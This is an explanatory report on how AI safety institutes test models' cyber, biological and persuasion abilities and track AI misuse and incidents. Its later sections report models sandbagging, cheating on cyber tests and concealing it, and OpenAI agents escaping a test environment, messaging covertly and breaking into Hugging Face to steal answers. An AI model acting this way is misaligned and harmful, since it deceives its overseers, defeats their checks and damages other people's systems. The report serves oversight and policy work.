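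Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in six of ten attempts. The difference between three and six successes in ten could easily be due to chance. But the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which the earlier version had not done.

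These networks were easy targets because they had no defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it started with access to them. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but that the test could not show whether it would succeed against good defences.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and that the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. The builders of earlier ranges had planted a weak route for models to find. In Zero Energy they planted none. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)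 gave the results for three OpenAI models, including one from November:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in a row rule out a low success rate, though they do not prove that the model always succeeds. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of such a run. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer.

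AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out further limits. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold. Automated security controls were running, but no security team was watching. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users or cloud systems. For the nine-step ransomware model, the test provides good evidence about the steps after the break-in, weaker evidence about the break-in itself, and no evidence about whether an alert defender would have stopped the attack.

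A range can exaggerate the difference between two models, because a model that gets almost to the end still counts as failing. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, used a wider set of challenges and found a smaller but still large improvement. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges, a limit that was less clear from the range results.

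Tests for loss of control still consist mostly of separate tasks. In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of AISI's self-replication tests, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. But these tasks are simplified, and a model copying itself in the real world would have to complete a sequence of them without anyone noticing. If four independent stages each had a 60% chance of success, a model would complete all four only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). The Trends Report found that models did best at the early stages and struggled with later ones, so the average is weak evidence of whether any model could complete the sequence.

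### Studies with human participants

In an uplift study, volunteers are randomly assigned to work with or without an AI model, so the two groups should otherwise be similar on average. In one such study, AISI asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for a virology experiment. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used AI as for those who had only the internet, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are successes divided by failures, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded (odds of 1 to 4), odds 4.7 times as high would mean a success rate of 54% in the AI group.

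In a larger trial, help with writing a plan did not lead to greater success in the laboratory. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes an eight-week experiment that the organisation Active Site ran in 2025 with 153 novices. They attempted hands-on laboratory tasks, half with access to AI models and half with only the internet. Overall success rates did not differ significantly, but with about 77 people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest effect.

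Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had made consequential mistakes that models from 2026 no longer make. They think a repeat of the trial might find greater uplift, which is plausible, but nobody has yet shown this with a new group of novices. An eight-week trial takes so long to plan, run and analyse that newer models may have replaced the ones it tested by the time the results appear.

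Cybersecurity studies are quicker because the whole task happens on a computer. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that participants with chatbots from August 2025 found the harder practical tasks very difficult, even with eight hours to work on them. It finds that people with no security expertise can now solve all of those tasks in under an hour if they can install a coding agent, which runs commands itself instead of only giving advice. The comparison combines two changes, better models and the move from chatbots to agents, so it doesn't show which was responsible. For a threat model of amateur crime, however, the combined effect is what matters.

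The choice of comparison group also affects the result. AISI found that larger models were better at changing people's political views in conversation. But it also found that people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned almost the same amount as people who used internet search. A model can therefore become more persuasive without leaving its users less informed than internet search would.

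### How fast abilities are growing

To warn of future harm, a safety body needs to know how quickly test results are changing. Percentage scores are a poor guide because they stop at 100%. AISI therefore also measures the length of task that a model can complete, using the time a human expert would need. It calls this the model's time horizon and calculates it in three steps:

1. Estimate how long each cyber task would take an expert. AISI timed people on more than a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.
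2. Run the model on every task and fit a curve that relates its success rate to the length of the task.
3. Find the length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, such as 80%.

Based on the test results, AISI would expect Claude Sonnet 4.5 to succeed 80% of the time at similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The model itself may take more or less time.

The Trends Report put the time horizon for a 50% success rate at less than ten minutes in early 2023 and more than an hour by mid-2025. The horizon had doubled roughly every eight months, which AISI described as an upper bound on the doubling time. In February 2026 AISI revised its estimate to 4.7 months, based on models released since late 2024, when developers introduced "reasoning" models that work through a problem step by step before answering. Part of the change may come from leaving out the slower early years.

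AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* found that its new estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was removed. AISI also analysed data from METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI completes long software tasks, and found a doubling time of 4.2 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the 4.7-month trend. In May 2026, AISI said it was unclear whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

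The doubling time also depends on the token budget. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare old and new models, but newer models make better use of larger budgets. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. It also made the trend over the previous year about 60% steeper, which would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9.

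### Extrapolating the trend

If the doubling time stays the same, the future level follows from a simple formula, in which *t* is the number of months ahead and *d* is the doubling time in months:

capability after *t* months = today's level × 2^(*t*/*d*)

If today's time horizon is 2 hours, the level at the smaller budget, then with *d* = 8 it doubles 24 ÷ 8 = 3 times in two years and reaches 2 × 2³ = 16 hours. With *d* = 4, it doubles six times and reaches 2 × 2⁶ = 128 hours, or more than three working weeks.

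| Months ahead | Time horizon if *d* = 8 | Time horizon if *d* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 8 | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| 12 | 5.7 hours | 16 hours |
| 24 | 16 hours | 128 hours |

Governments more often need to know when models will reach a given level. Rearranging the formula gives *t* = *d* × log₂(target ÷ today's level). If models can handle 2-hour tasks today, a 40-hour target is 20 times as long, or about 4.3 doublings away. Models would reach it in 35 months if *d* is 8 months, and in 17 months if *d* is 4 months.

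If today's level is 14 hours, as AISI found with the larger budget, the same target is 1.5 doublings away, or 12 months with *d* = 8 and 6 months with *d* = 4. The choice of budget therefore changes the forecast more than halving the doubling time does. The 14-hour figure is also partly an extrapolation, because the longest task in the set AISI described in May would take an expert 12 hours.

AISI stresses that its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a law. Progress has come from better algorithms, more and better data, and more computing power, so a shortage of any of these could slow it. A new technique could speed it up, as reasoning models apparently did in late 2024. The trend could also fail because longer tasks differ in kind from shorter ones. For example, a week-long intrusion gives defenders more time to notice it, but a test without defenders does not capture this.

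AISI's tests may become too easy to measure the trend before the trend itself ends. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. Once a model passes every test, its score can't show how much further its ability extends. AISI is building harder tests, but OpenAI's models solved Zero Energy, which was meant to be one of them, the first time AISI used it.

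### The gap between closed and open-weight models

The most capable models are usually closed. Developers lose control of an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so the lag between closed and open-weight models gives some warning of when an ability will become available without a closed model's protections.

AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by testing an open-weight model, finding the closed model with a similar score, and counting the months between their release dates. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The 4-month figure came from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 (June 2026) performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The 7-month figure came from cyber ranges, on which GLM-5.2 only matched Claude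 Opus 4.5 (November 2025). AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. A long run on a range cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

AISI warned in July that its estimate did not show whether open-weight developers could match the big jumps of the spring. By December, one of them, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had done so. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's open-weight model, whose weights came out in November, with an Anthropic model from June. The two performed about equally on three new ranges with stronger defences than the earlier ones, and neither completed AISI's hardest range. AISI concluded that the gap between open-weight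 and closed models had broadly held.

The danger can grow even if the gap in months stays constant, because open-weight models keep getting more capable. If the gap remains at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model will match the November 2026 abilities of GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027. Anyone with enough computing power could then run a model capable of the Zero Energy results, which AISI obtained with safeguards off. This estimate extrapolates from a handful of models and could prove wrong if even one developer stopped publishing weights, but it gives cyber defenders a date to plan for.

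### How much better tools would add

A test measures a model together with its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and divides up its work. People keep improving this software after a model's release. When AISI's staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model, the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Their best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens a basic one needed. A criminal group could make similar improvements months after a government had finished its tests.

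A tight token budget can hide abilities in the same way. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens. The number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a person would take, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for a serious attack. But on a set of medical questions, extra tokens soon stopped helping, probably because a model can't check its answers there as it can when it runs a program.

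AISI has responded by testing models at several budgets and reporting how the score changes. It is also trying to find the smallest budget at which a model stops reaching harder tasks, and to predict the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones. It has published a protocol for experiments that try to draw out a model's full ability. The institute describes the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", and this applies to its tests in general. It often lacks the access needed to train a closed model further, whereas anyone can retrain an open-weight one.

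### Whether a model behaves differently in a test

A model that recognised a test could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, and evaluators would then underestimate its capabilities. AISI has confirmed that models can do this subtly when told to. Models can also learn a lot about their surroundings. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in an isolated test environment had worked out who was operating it and identified the institute by name.

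AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of past tests for sandbagging that nobody had asked for. The search found no model that stated an intention to underperform in its reasoning, although in a few cases models noticed that they were in a test and acted differently. The lack of such statements is reassuring only if models write down such intentions, and AISI's later work on rule-breaking suggests that they often do not.

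AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* looked for cases in which a model broke the rules of a cyber test to get the answer, and found that every model it examined tried this at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. The models often did not mention the forbidden action in their reasoning, and did not reliably admit to it when asked. Because successful cheating would make a model look more capable than it is, AISI's staff read the records by hand before publishing results. To the best of their knowledge, no reported score depends on cheating. However, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

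AISI is also developing probes to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They worked well on small models but less well on a larger model doing a more complex task. For now, a high score that has passed a check for cheating is much stronger evidence of a model's ability than a low score is of its inability. GPT-6.2 Astra must be able to complete Zero Energy, because it did so 12 times, but a model that fails may lack the ability, have too small a budget or not be trying.

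### Whether criminals would use the ability

As the extortion example showed, test results can help estimate an attacker's success rate but not the number of attackers. The median cost of $168 for a successful run on Zero Energy suggests money would not be much of an obstacle. But a criminal also needs a model without working safeguards, a target, a way to collect the ransom and some confidence of not getting caught.

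AISI acknowledges in the Trends Report that performance in controlled tests may not carry over to the real world, and it has tried to make its tests more realistic. It has developed a method for measuring how much text-based models help with three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. Its engineers also had models search the institute's own cloud systems for configuration errors, which AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes as a test in a real-world setting. The next version of Zero Energy will test break-ins from outside separately from attacks that start with a foothold, and AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges.

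Making tests more realistic can also make them riskier. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after agents with internet access acted against real systems, and resumed most testing around the start of October with tighter controls. The institute ran Zero Energy without internet access, which is safer but less realistic.

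Even a perfect simulation would not show how many people will try what it simulates. To estimate that number, a safety body needs evidence of what people are already doing with AI.

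## What monitoring of AI in use reveals

A government can look for AI misuse and failures in news stories, complaints to regulators, police records, surveys, developers' logs and mandatory reports. Each source depends on someone noticing an event and having a reason to record it, so each covers a different part of what happens.

### Public incident databases

In mid-September 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,000 events. An event gets in only if the press covers it, and software does nearly all the sorting. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps:

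1. A news service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups those about the same event and passes on the groups that concern AI.
2. A language model removes the groups that look irrelevant, and a larger model labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events.
3. The models then label each article separately. If most of the articles contradict the group's label, the label changes.
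4. Another model compares the event with the ten most similar entries and decides whether to merge them.

About 1,000 AI-related events enter this process each day. The OECD puts the number that come out at around 10 a day in one passage and 30 in another.

The OECD defines an incident as an event in which AI directly or indirectly led to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. In practice, hazards include much more than near misses. Of 16 entries dated 1 to 16 September 2026, eight were hazards, and six of those were warnings, plans or debates, such as a bank chief executive's remarks about job losses. Only one was a near miss, in which police intervened after a teenager in Argentina used ChatGPT to plan a school attack.

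The AI Incident Database, which collects harms and near harms from AI systems in use, relies more on people. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, and each new incident gets a number. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) listed 101 new incidents for August to October 2025. Atherton's next roundup listed 108, and judging by the incident numbers, there were 109 in the period covered by the one after that. Atherton (2026) listed 148 for May to July 2026.

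Atherton warns against reading this apparent 36% increase in one quarter as a rise in harm. Reports of faked election videos in Kosovo had led him to search the country's older local news, and at least 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, including 14 of the 25 entries on political influence. Without those 15, the increase is 22%. The 148 also include older robotaxi and chatbot cases that he was catching up on.

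The growth is harder to dismiss over longer periods. Booth (2026) reports in TIME that incidents in the database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October. TechRound (2026) reports 346 incidents for 2025, of which 179 involved deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of people).

More AI incidents in the news could reflect more news about AI. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a talk on the OECD's monitor, found that incidents were increasing in number but stable as a proportion of all AI-related events. According to the monitor's website, their share of AI news is now falling. Neither figure measures the risk per use of AI, because the denominator is news. For example, the share of incidents would fall if journalists wrote more stories about AI companies' stock prices, even if the risk stayed the same.

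### Complaints, crime figures and surveys

Regulators and the police receive reports from victims, so they can learn of cases that no newspaper covers. However, police classify crimes by the offence, not the tool used. A woman who loses her savings to a scammer using a cloned voice reports a fraud, and she may never find out that the voice was artificial.

Incident monitors and crime surveys can produce very different counts of the same harm. In one case in the OECD's monitor, a criminal group in Taiwan used AI to change its members' voices and pose as women in romance scams. The group defrauded more than 20,000 people of over NT$900 million, and police arrested 57 suspects. The case is one incident in the monitor, whereas a crime survey could count more than 20,000 victims.

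A government could combine the strengths of both by checking a random sample of fraud files for signs of AI. If investigators found AI in 40 of 400 files, they could estimate that 10% of recorded frauds involved it, give or take 3 percentage points. With 100,000 recorded frauds, that would be about 7,000 to 13,000 cases. The estimate would still miss victims who never complained and cases in which the AI left no trace.

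Britain's criminal misuse team, which the AI Security Institute runs with the Home Office, has so far described more work on testing models than on counting cases of misuse. One of the team's priorities is preventing offenders from using AI to make child sexual abuse images, according to ADS Advance's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025). In one project, staff wrote requests for technical help with crimes such as embezzlement, reworded them many times and sent them to a range of models. A language model then graded each reply as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal.

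The rate at which models comply with criminals' requests does not show how often criminals make them. The AI Security Institute plans to study how often they do by working with developers and the police to analyse usage data on criminal prompts. Multiplying the two rates would give a first estimate of how much help models give criminals.

In Australia, much of the information about harms from AI is likely to reach the regulators for privacy, consumer protection, online safety, workers' rights and discrimination. Australia's AI Safety Institute describes the laws these regulators enforce as largely technology-neutral. That helps victims, who need not prove that AI was involved, but it makes monitoring harder. A complaint about a faked celebrity endorsement will look like any other complaint about misleading advertising unless the regulator asks whether AI was involved. The institute has promised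 to study AI's effects on families and businesses, but its account of its monitoring does not yet specify which harms it will count.

Usage surveys can reach people who never complain, and they give a better estimate than news coverage of how many people use AI, which is needed to calculate incident rates. If incidents rose by 50% while the number of users doubled, incidents per user would fall by 25%, even though 50% more people would be harmed. Surveys are a poor way to study crime, since offenders have little reason to answer honestly and victims can report only what they noticed.

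### Developers' reports on misuse

Unlike regulators, developers can see what people ask their models to do. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert influence operation whose members used ChatGPT to write posts, automate logins and polish internal work reports. Those work reports revealed how the operation protected itself from discovery.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company disrupted and reported between February 2024 and October 2025. The count excludes any networks that OpenAI did not find or chose not to report. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that malicious groups seldom use only one platform and sometimes use several AI models, so each developer may see only part of an operation. No developer sees what a criminal does with an open-weight model on a private computer.

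Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and seven areas of harm, including cyber-attacks, fraud and biological misuse. In its extortion cases, people Anthropic suspects of belonging to the criminal collective ShinyHunters stole data and threatened to publish it. In one attack, they went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. A threat model that assumes one victim per successful attack would greatly underestimate the harm in such a case. The cases show what is possible but don't indicate how common it is, because Anthropic selected the most notable and novel examples and says they are not typical.

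*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched the users' requests to MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' behaviour that SaferAI's researchers also used. Of these accounts, 67% had sought help with writing malware, but only 6.5% with moving between machines inside a network. Running malicious code was the hardest step in the ransomware model, so this suggests that many attackers are seeking help close to that step, though a request for malware does not show that the malware worked.

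Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score based on the user's intent and skill, the model's contribution and the possible damage. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The sample included hundreds of accounts, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Better detection is a likelier explanation, and the researchers accept that it may have contributed. They also left out banned accounts that they had too little detail about. The rise is therefore good evidence that dangerous use became more common among the accounts Anthropic examined, but weaker evidence about criminals in general.

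### What the law requires companies to report

Reporting laws require developers to disclose information they could otherwise choose to withhold. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a response to the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting until it may be too late. The law is meant to produce evidence that later policy can use.

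AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

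A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve an AI model that gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyber-attack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded human control.

New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version brought key definitions into line with California's (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It covers essentially the same four kinds of incident as California's law (*Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, Kris Yotam's wiki), but gives developers much less time to report them.

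Article 73 of the EU's AI Act instead requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that decide who gets a loan, to report serious incidents. A serious incident is a malfunction or other event that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. DLA Piper (2025) notes that companies have criticised many of these terms as vague. A separate duty covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risk.

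| | California | New York | EU, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models | Providers of high-risk systems |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | National market surveillance authorities |
| How soon | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Promptly |
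| From when | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 in the original timetable |
| Can an event without harm count? | Yes, if a model deceives its developer as described above | Yes, on the same condition | No |

The European date became uncertain in November 2025, when the Commission proposed delaying much of the Act until December 2027 (Euronews, 2025). According to Agent Liability EU, an AI compliance website, the EU had to adopt the delay before 2 August 2026 for it to take effect on time.

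The differences between these laws matter more than their deadlines. If a bank's AI system unlawfully refused loans to people of one ethnicity, the bank's supplier might have to report it in Europe, but no developer would have to in California or New York. In the later year of the invented extortion example, 120 councils each lost £1 million to gangs that used AI. Probably none of these laws would require a report of those attacks, because nobody died, no single loss came near $1 billion, and humans directed the attacks.

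The American definitions have already excluded an important case. California decided that a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face did not meet the threshold in its AI safety law, SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). An official who sees no reports under the law therefore cannot conclude that nothing serious has happened.

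Another part of SB 53 may reveal dangers before any incident occurs. Large developers must send the state summaries, by default every three months, of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. But these summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state's first annual report on incidents, due from January 2027, will contain only anonymised totals. California may share incident reports with the federal government, but the law gives institutes in London or Canberra no right to see them.

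### Why counts warn late

Suppose that a country records 20 cases of an AI-enabled crime each year. If the cases are independent and their underlying rate is steady, the standard deviation of the yearly count is the square root of the average:

√20 ≈ 4.5

If the underlying rate is 20 cases a year, about two-thirds of years will have between 16 and 24 cases. A 20% rise in the rate, to 24, could not be detected in a single year because the increase of four cases is smaller than one standard deviation. Even at the old rate, about 21% of years would have 24 cases or more.

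To keep false alarms to fewer than 5% of years, officials would have to set an alarm at 29 cases. At the new, higher rate, the annual count would have only an 18% chance of reaching 29.

Adding years together makes the increase easier to detect, but only slowly. After five years at the new rate, officials would expect 120 cases instead of 100. The standard deviation for a total of 100 is 10, so the increase would equal two standard deviations. This assumes they know the old rate exactly; if they know it only from earlier counts, they need about 11 years of data on each side of the change. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task that models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that pace continued, the length would double nearly 13 times in five years.

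Larger counts make a rise easier to see:

| Recorded cases a year | Standard deviation | A 20% rise, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 22 | 4.5 |
| 2,000 | 45 | 8.9 |

A modest change can therefore show up within a year in national fraud figures, but not in figures for rare and severe incidents. Real cases also tend to come in clusters, because a gang that succeeds once will try again. If the 20 cases came in five groups of four, the standard deviation would double to about 9.

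A large enough change is detectable even when the numbers are small. In the extortion example, successful attacks rose from 40 to 120 a year, too large a rise to mistake for chance. But monitoring would reveal it only after 80 more public bodies than usual had lost money.

The same arithmetic applies to the AI Incident Database, where the quarterly count rose from 109 to 148. The standard deviation of the difference between two such counts is about 16, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a rise of 39. But 15 of the later incidents were added because one editor decided to research Kosovo. Without them, the rise is 24, or about 1.5 standard deviations, which chance could easily produce.

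### Missing, repeated and redefined cases

Chance would affect the counts even if every case were recorded, and most cases probably are not. The OECD acknowledges that its monitor is likely to contain only a subset of incidents. If 10% of cases are recorded, 200 cases produce 20 records. If victims then become more willing to come forward and the share rises to 15%, the same 200 cases produce 30 records, a 50% increase. New York's reporting duty could similarly raise the number of recorded cases in 2027 without any rise in actual cases.

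Analysts can use two lists of cases to estimate how many cases are missing from both. Suppose the police know of 60 cases, a public database has 40, and 12 are on both lists. The database contains 12 of the 60 police cases, or 20%. If it contains the same share of all cases, the total is 40 ÷ 20% = 200. The two lists together contain 88 cases, so 112 are missing from both.

This works only if a case on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. AI incident lists are often not independent in this way, because the press covers a developer's misuse report and the databases then collect the press coverage. This inflates the overlap between the lists, which makes the estimate of missing cases too low.

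Media monitoring can also count one story twice. The OECD adds articles to an event for four days and warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. Its monitor can split a story even sooner. Two entries, dated 10 and 11 September 2026, both appear to describe Anthropic's September report. The monitor can also merge unrelated stories. An entry from 4 September combines the break-in at Hugging Face with a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft.

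Reports of old incidents also keep arriving. Atherton's roundup of May to July 2026 includes a wrongful arrest from 2021 and a failed earthquake alert from 2023. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database updates its totals even for past years. The most recent year is therefore usually the least complete, which can hide a rise when a government most needs to see it. A fair comparison between years would count the cases known at the same point after each year ended.

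The rules for counting incidents also change. In November 2024 the OECD replaced its older classification software with language models, and it has been relabelling earlier events with the new method. Until it finishes, part of any difference between the 2023 and 2025 figures may come from the change in software. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) also uses language models to classify the AI Incident Database's entries, because people can no longer keep up with the volume. A national body could guard against false trends by keeping a fixed sample of old cases and running each new version of its classifier on it.

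### What monitoring does better than a forecast

Monitoring can reveal harms that nobody had imagined and so nobody could have forecast. The AI Incident Database includes many events that few threat models would have covered. Scammers in Florida sent the owners of missing dogs AI-generated images of their pets and asked for money to pay the vet. In South Korea, an apparently AI-generated picture misled authorities who were looking for an escaped wolf. Someone reportedly used a message in Morse code to make a trading bot transfer $200,000 in digital tokens.

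None of these cases is a national emergency, but others could use the same methods at a larger scale. The dog scam, for instance, adds a new route to a threat model of fraud, in which criminals find people who have publicly described an urgent problem and fake evidence that it is about to be solved. A safety body would miss this if it only counted frauds, so it has to read individual cases, including the many that don't fit its categories.

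Guru and colleagues found the same problem in more serious cases. They could match all 13,873 malicious actions they observed to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. Yet the most dangerous user they had seen, an espionage group with the maximum risk score of 100, used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users did. The group was unusual because it had built software that let an AI agent carry out most stages of an attack by itself, and the catalogue had no category for that.

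Monitoring also supplies base rates, which measure how often harms happen now and are the starting point for any forecast of change. These can be reliable for common harms. Police figures, insurance claims and victim surveys can show roughly how much fraud a country has today, so a forecaster who predicts a tenfold rise has to explain what would cause it. Developers' data can also show which steps of an attack people already use AI for, which helps evaluators decide what to test next.

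The fact that a harm has not yet occurred is weak reassurance. If an event happened once a year on average, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in three years (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). Three years without an AI-assisted biological attack therefore make a rate well above one a year implausible, but they barely help distinguish a rate of one attack every ten years from one every thousand years. They are an even poorer guide to next year if the models available then can do things no earlier model could.

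## What the AI incidents of 2026 showed about early warning

To find out whether anyone saw a particular harm coming, investigators have to establish from individual cases what people knew, when they knew it and what they did, which a count of incidents cannot show. Companies, officials and journalists have documented three cases from mid-2026 in enough detail to try this. In all three, AI agents in a test or training exercise acted against other people's computer systems although nobody had told them to.

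| Case | Event | Detection | Disclosure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July, after warning signs in May and June | Hugging Face, by 16 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | OpenAI delays a new model and publishes its investigation on 26 August |
| The UK institute's cyber tests | 25–28 July | The institute, on 28 July | 4 August | The institute ends the tests within an hour and publishes an analysis on 23 October |
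| OpenAI and Services Australia | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | To the agency on 10 September; public by 24 September | The government starts a review in September and accepts its 18 recommendations on 10 November |

The Australian break-in happened first but came to light last. OpenAI found it while searching its old records after the Hugging Face incident.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

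Hugging Face runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the test's answers. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, when it did not yet know whose model was responsible (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). OpenAI admitted five days later that the model was its own.

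OpenAI's staff had seen parts of this incident before, although the company called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*). *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that around the end of May an internal team noticed some agents using a software tool as a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same message board, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. In early July, agents compromised the message-board software and caused an outage, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

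The episode continued on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, when agents in OpenAI's tests broke into OpenAI's own systems. They eventually gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure. The company later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also found that its training may have encouraged the behaviour, because the training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment to get around a broken or missing tool.

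Outsiders had described much of this pathway. In March, AISI published a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of isolated test environments. On 11 May, academics published ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents would later try to cheat on. It contains 898 tasks based on real software flaws, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced working attacks for 120 of them. OpenAI had helped to run the test, so it knew by then that its models could exploit flaws in real software.

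The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, which was online by late May, warned about where trouble would appear. It drew on documents in which Anthropic acknowledged that the most worrying behaviour of one of its models had emerged only during monitored internal use. The institute argued that developers should therefore rely less on tests before release and more on live monitoring and incident handling.

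Governments could read all of this, but only OpenAI could see the message board. The main cause was a model that OpenAI used only internally, and a safety body that tests models shortly before release may never examine such a model. Public authorities became involved afterwards. In late August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve documents.

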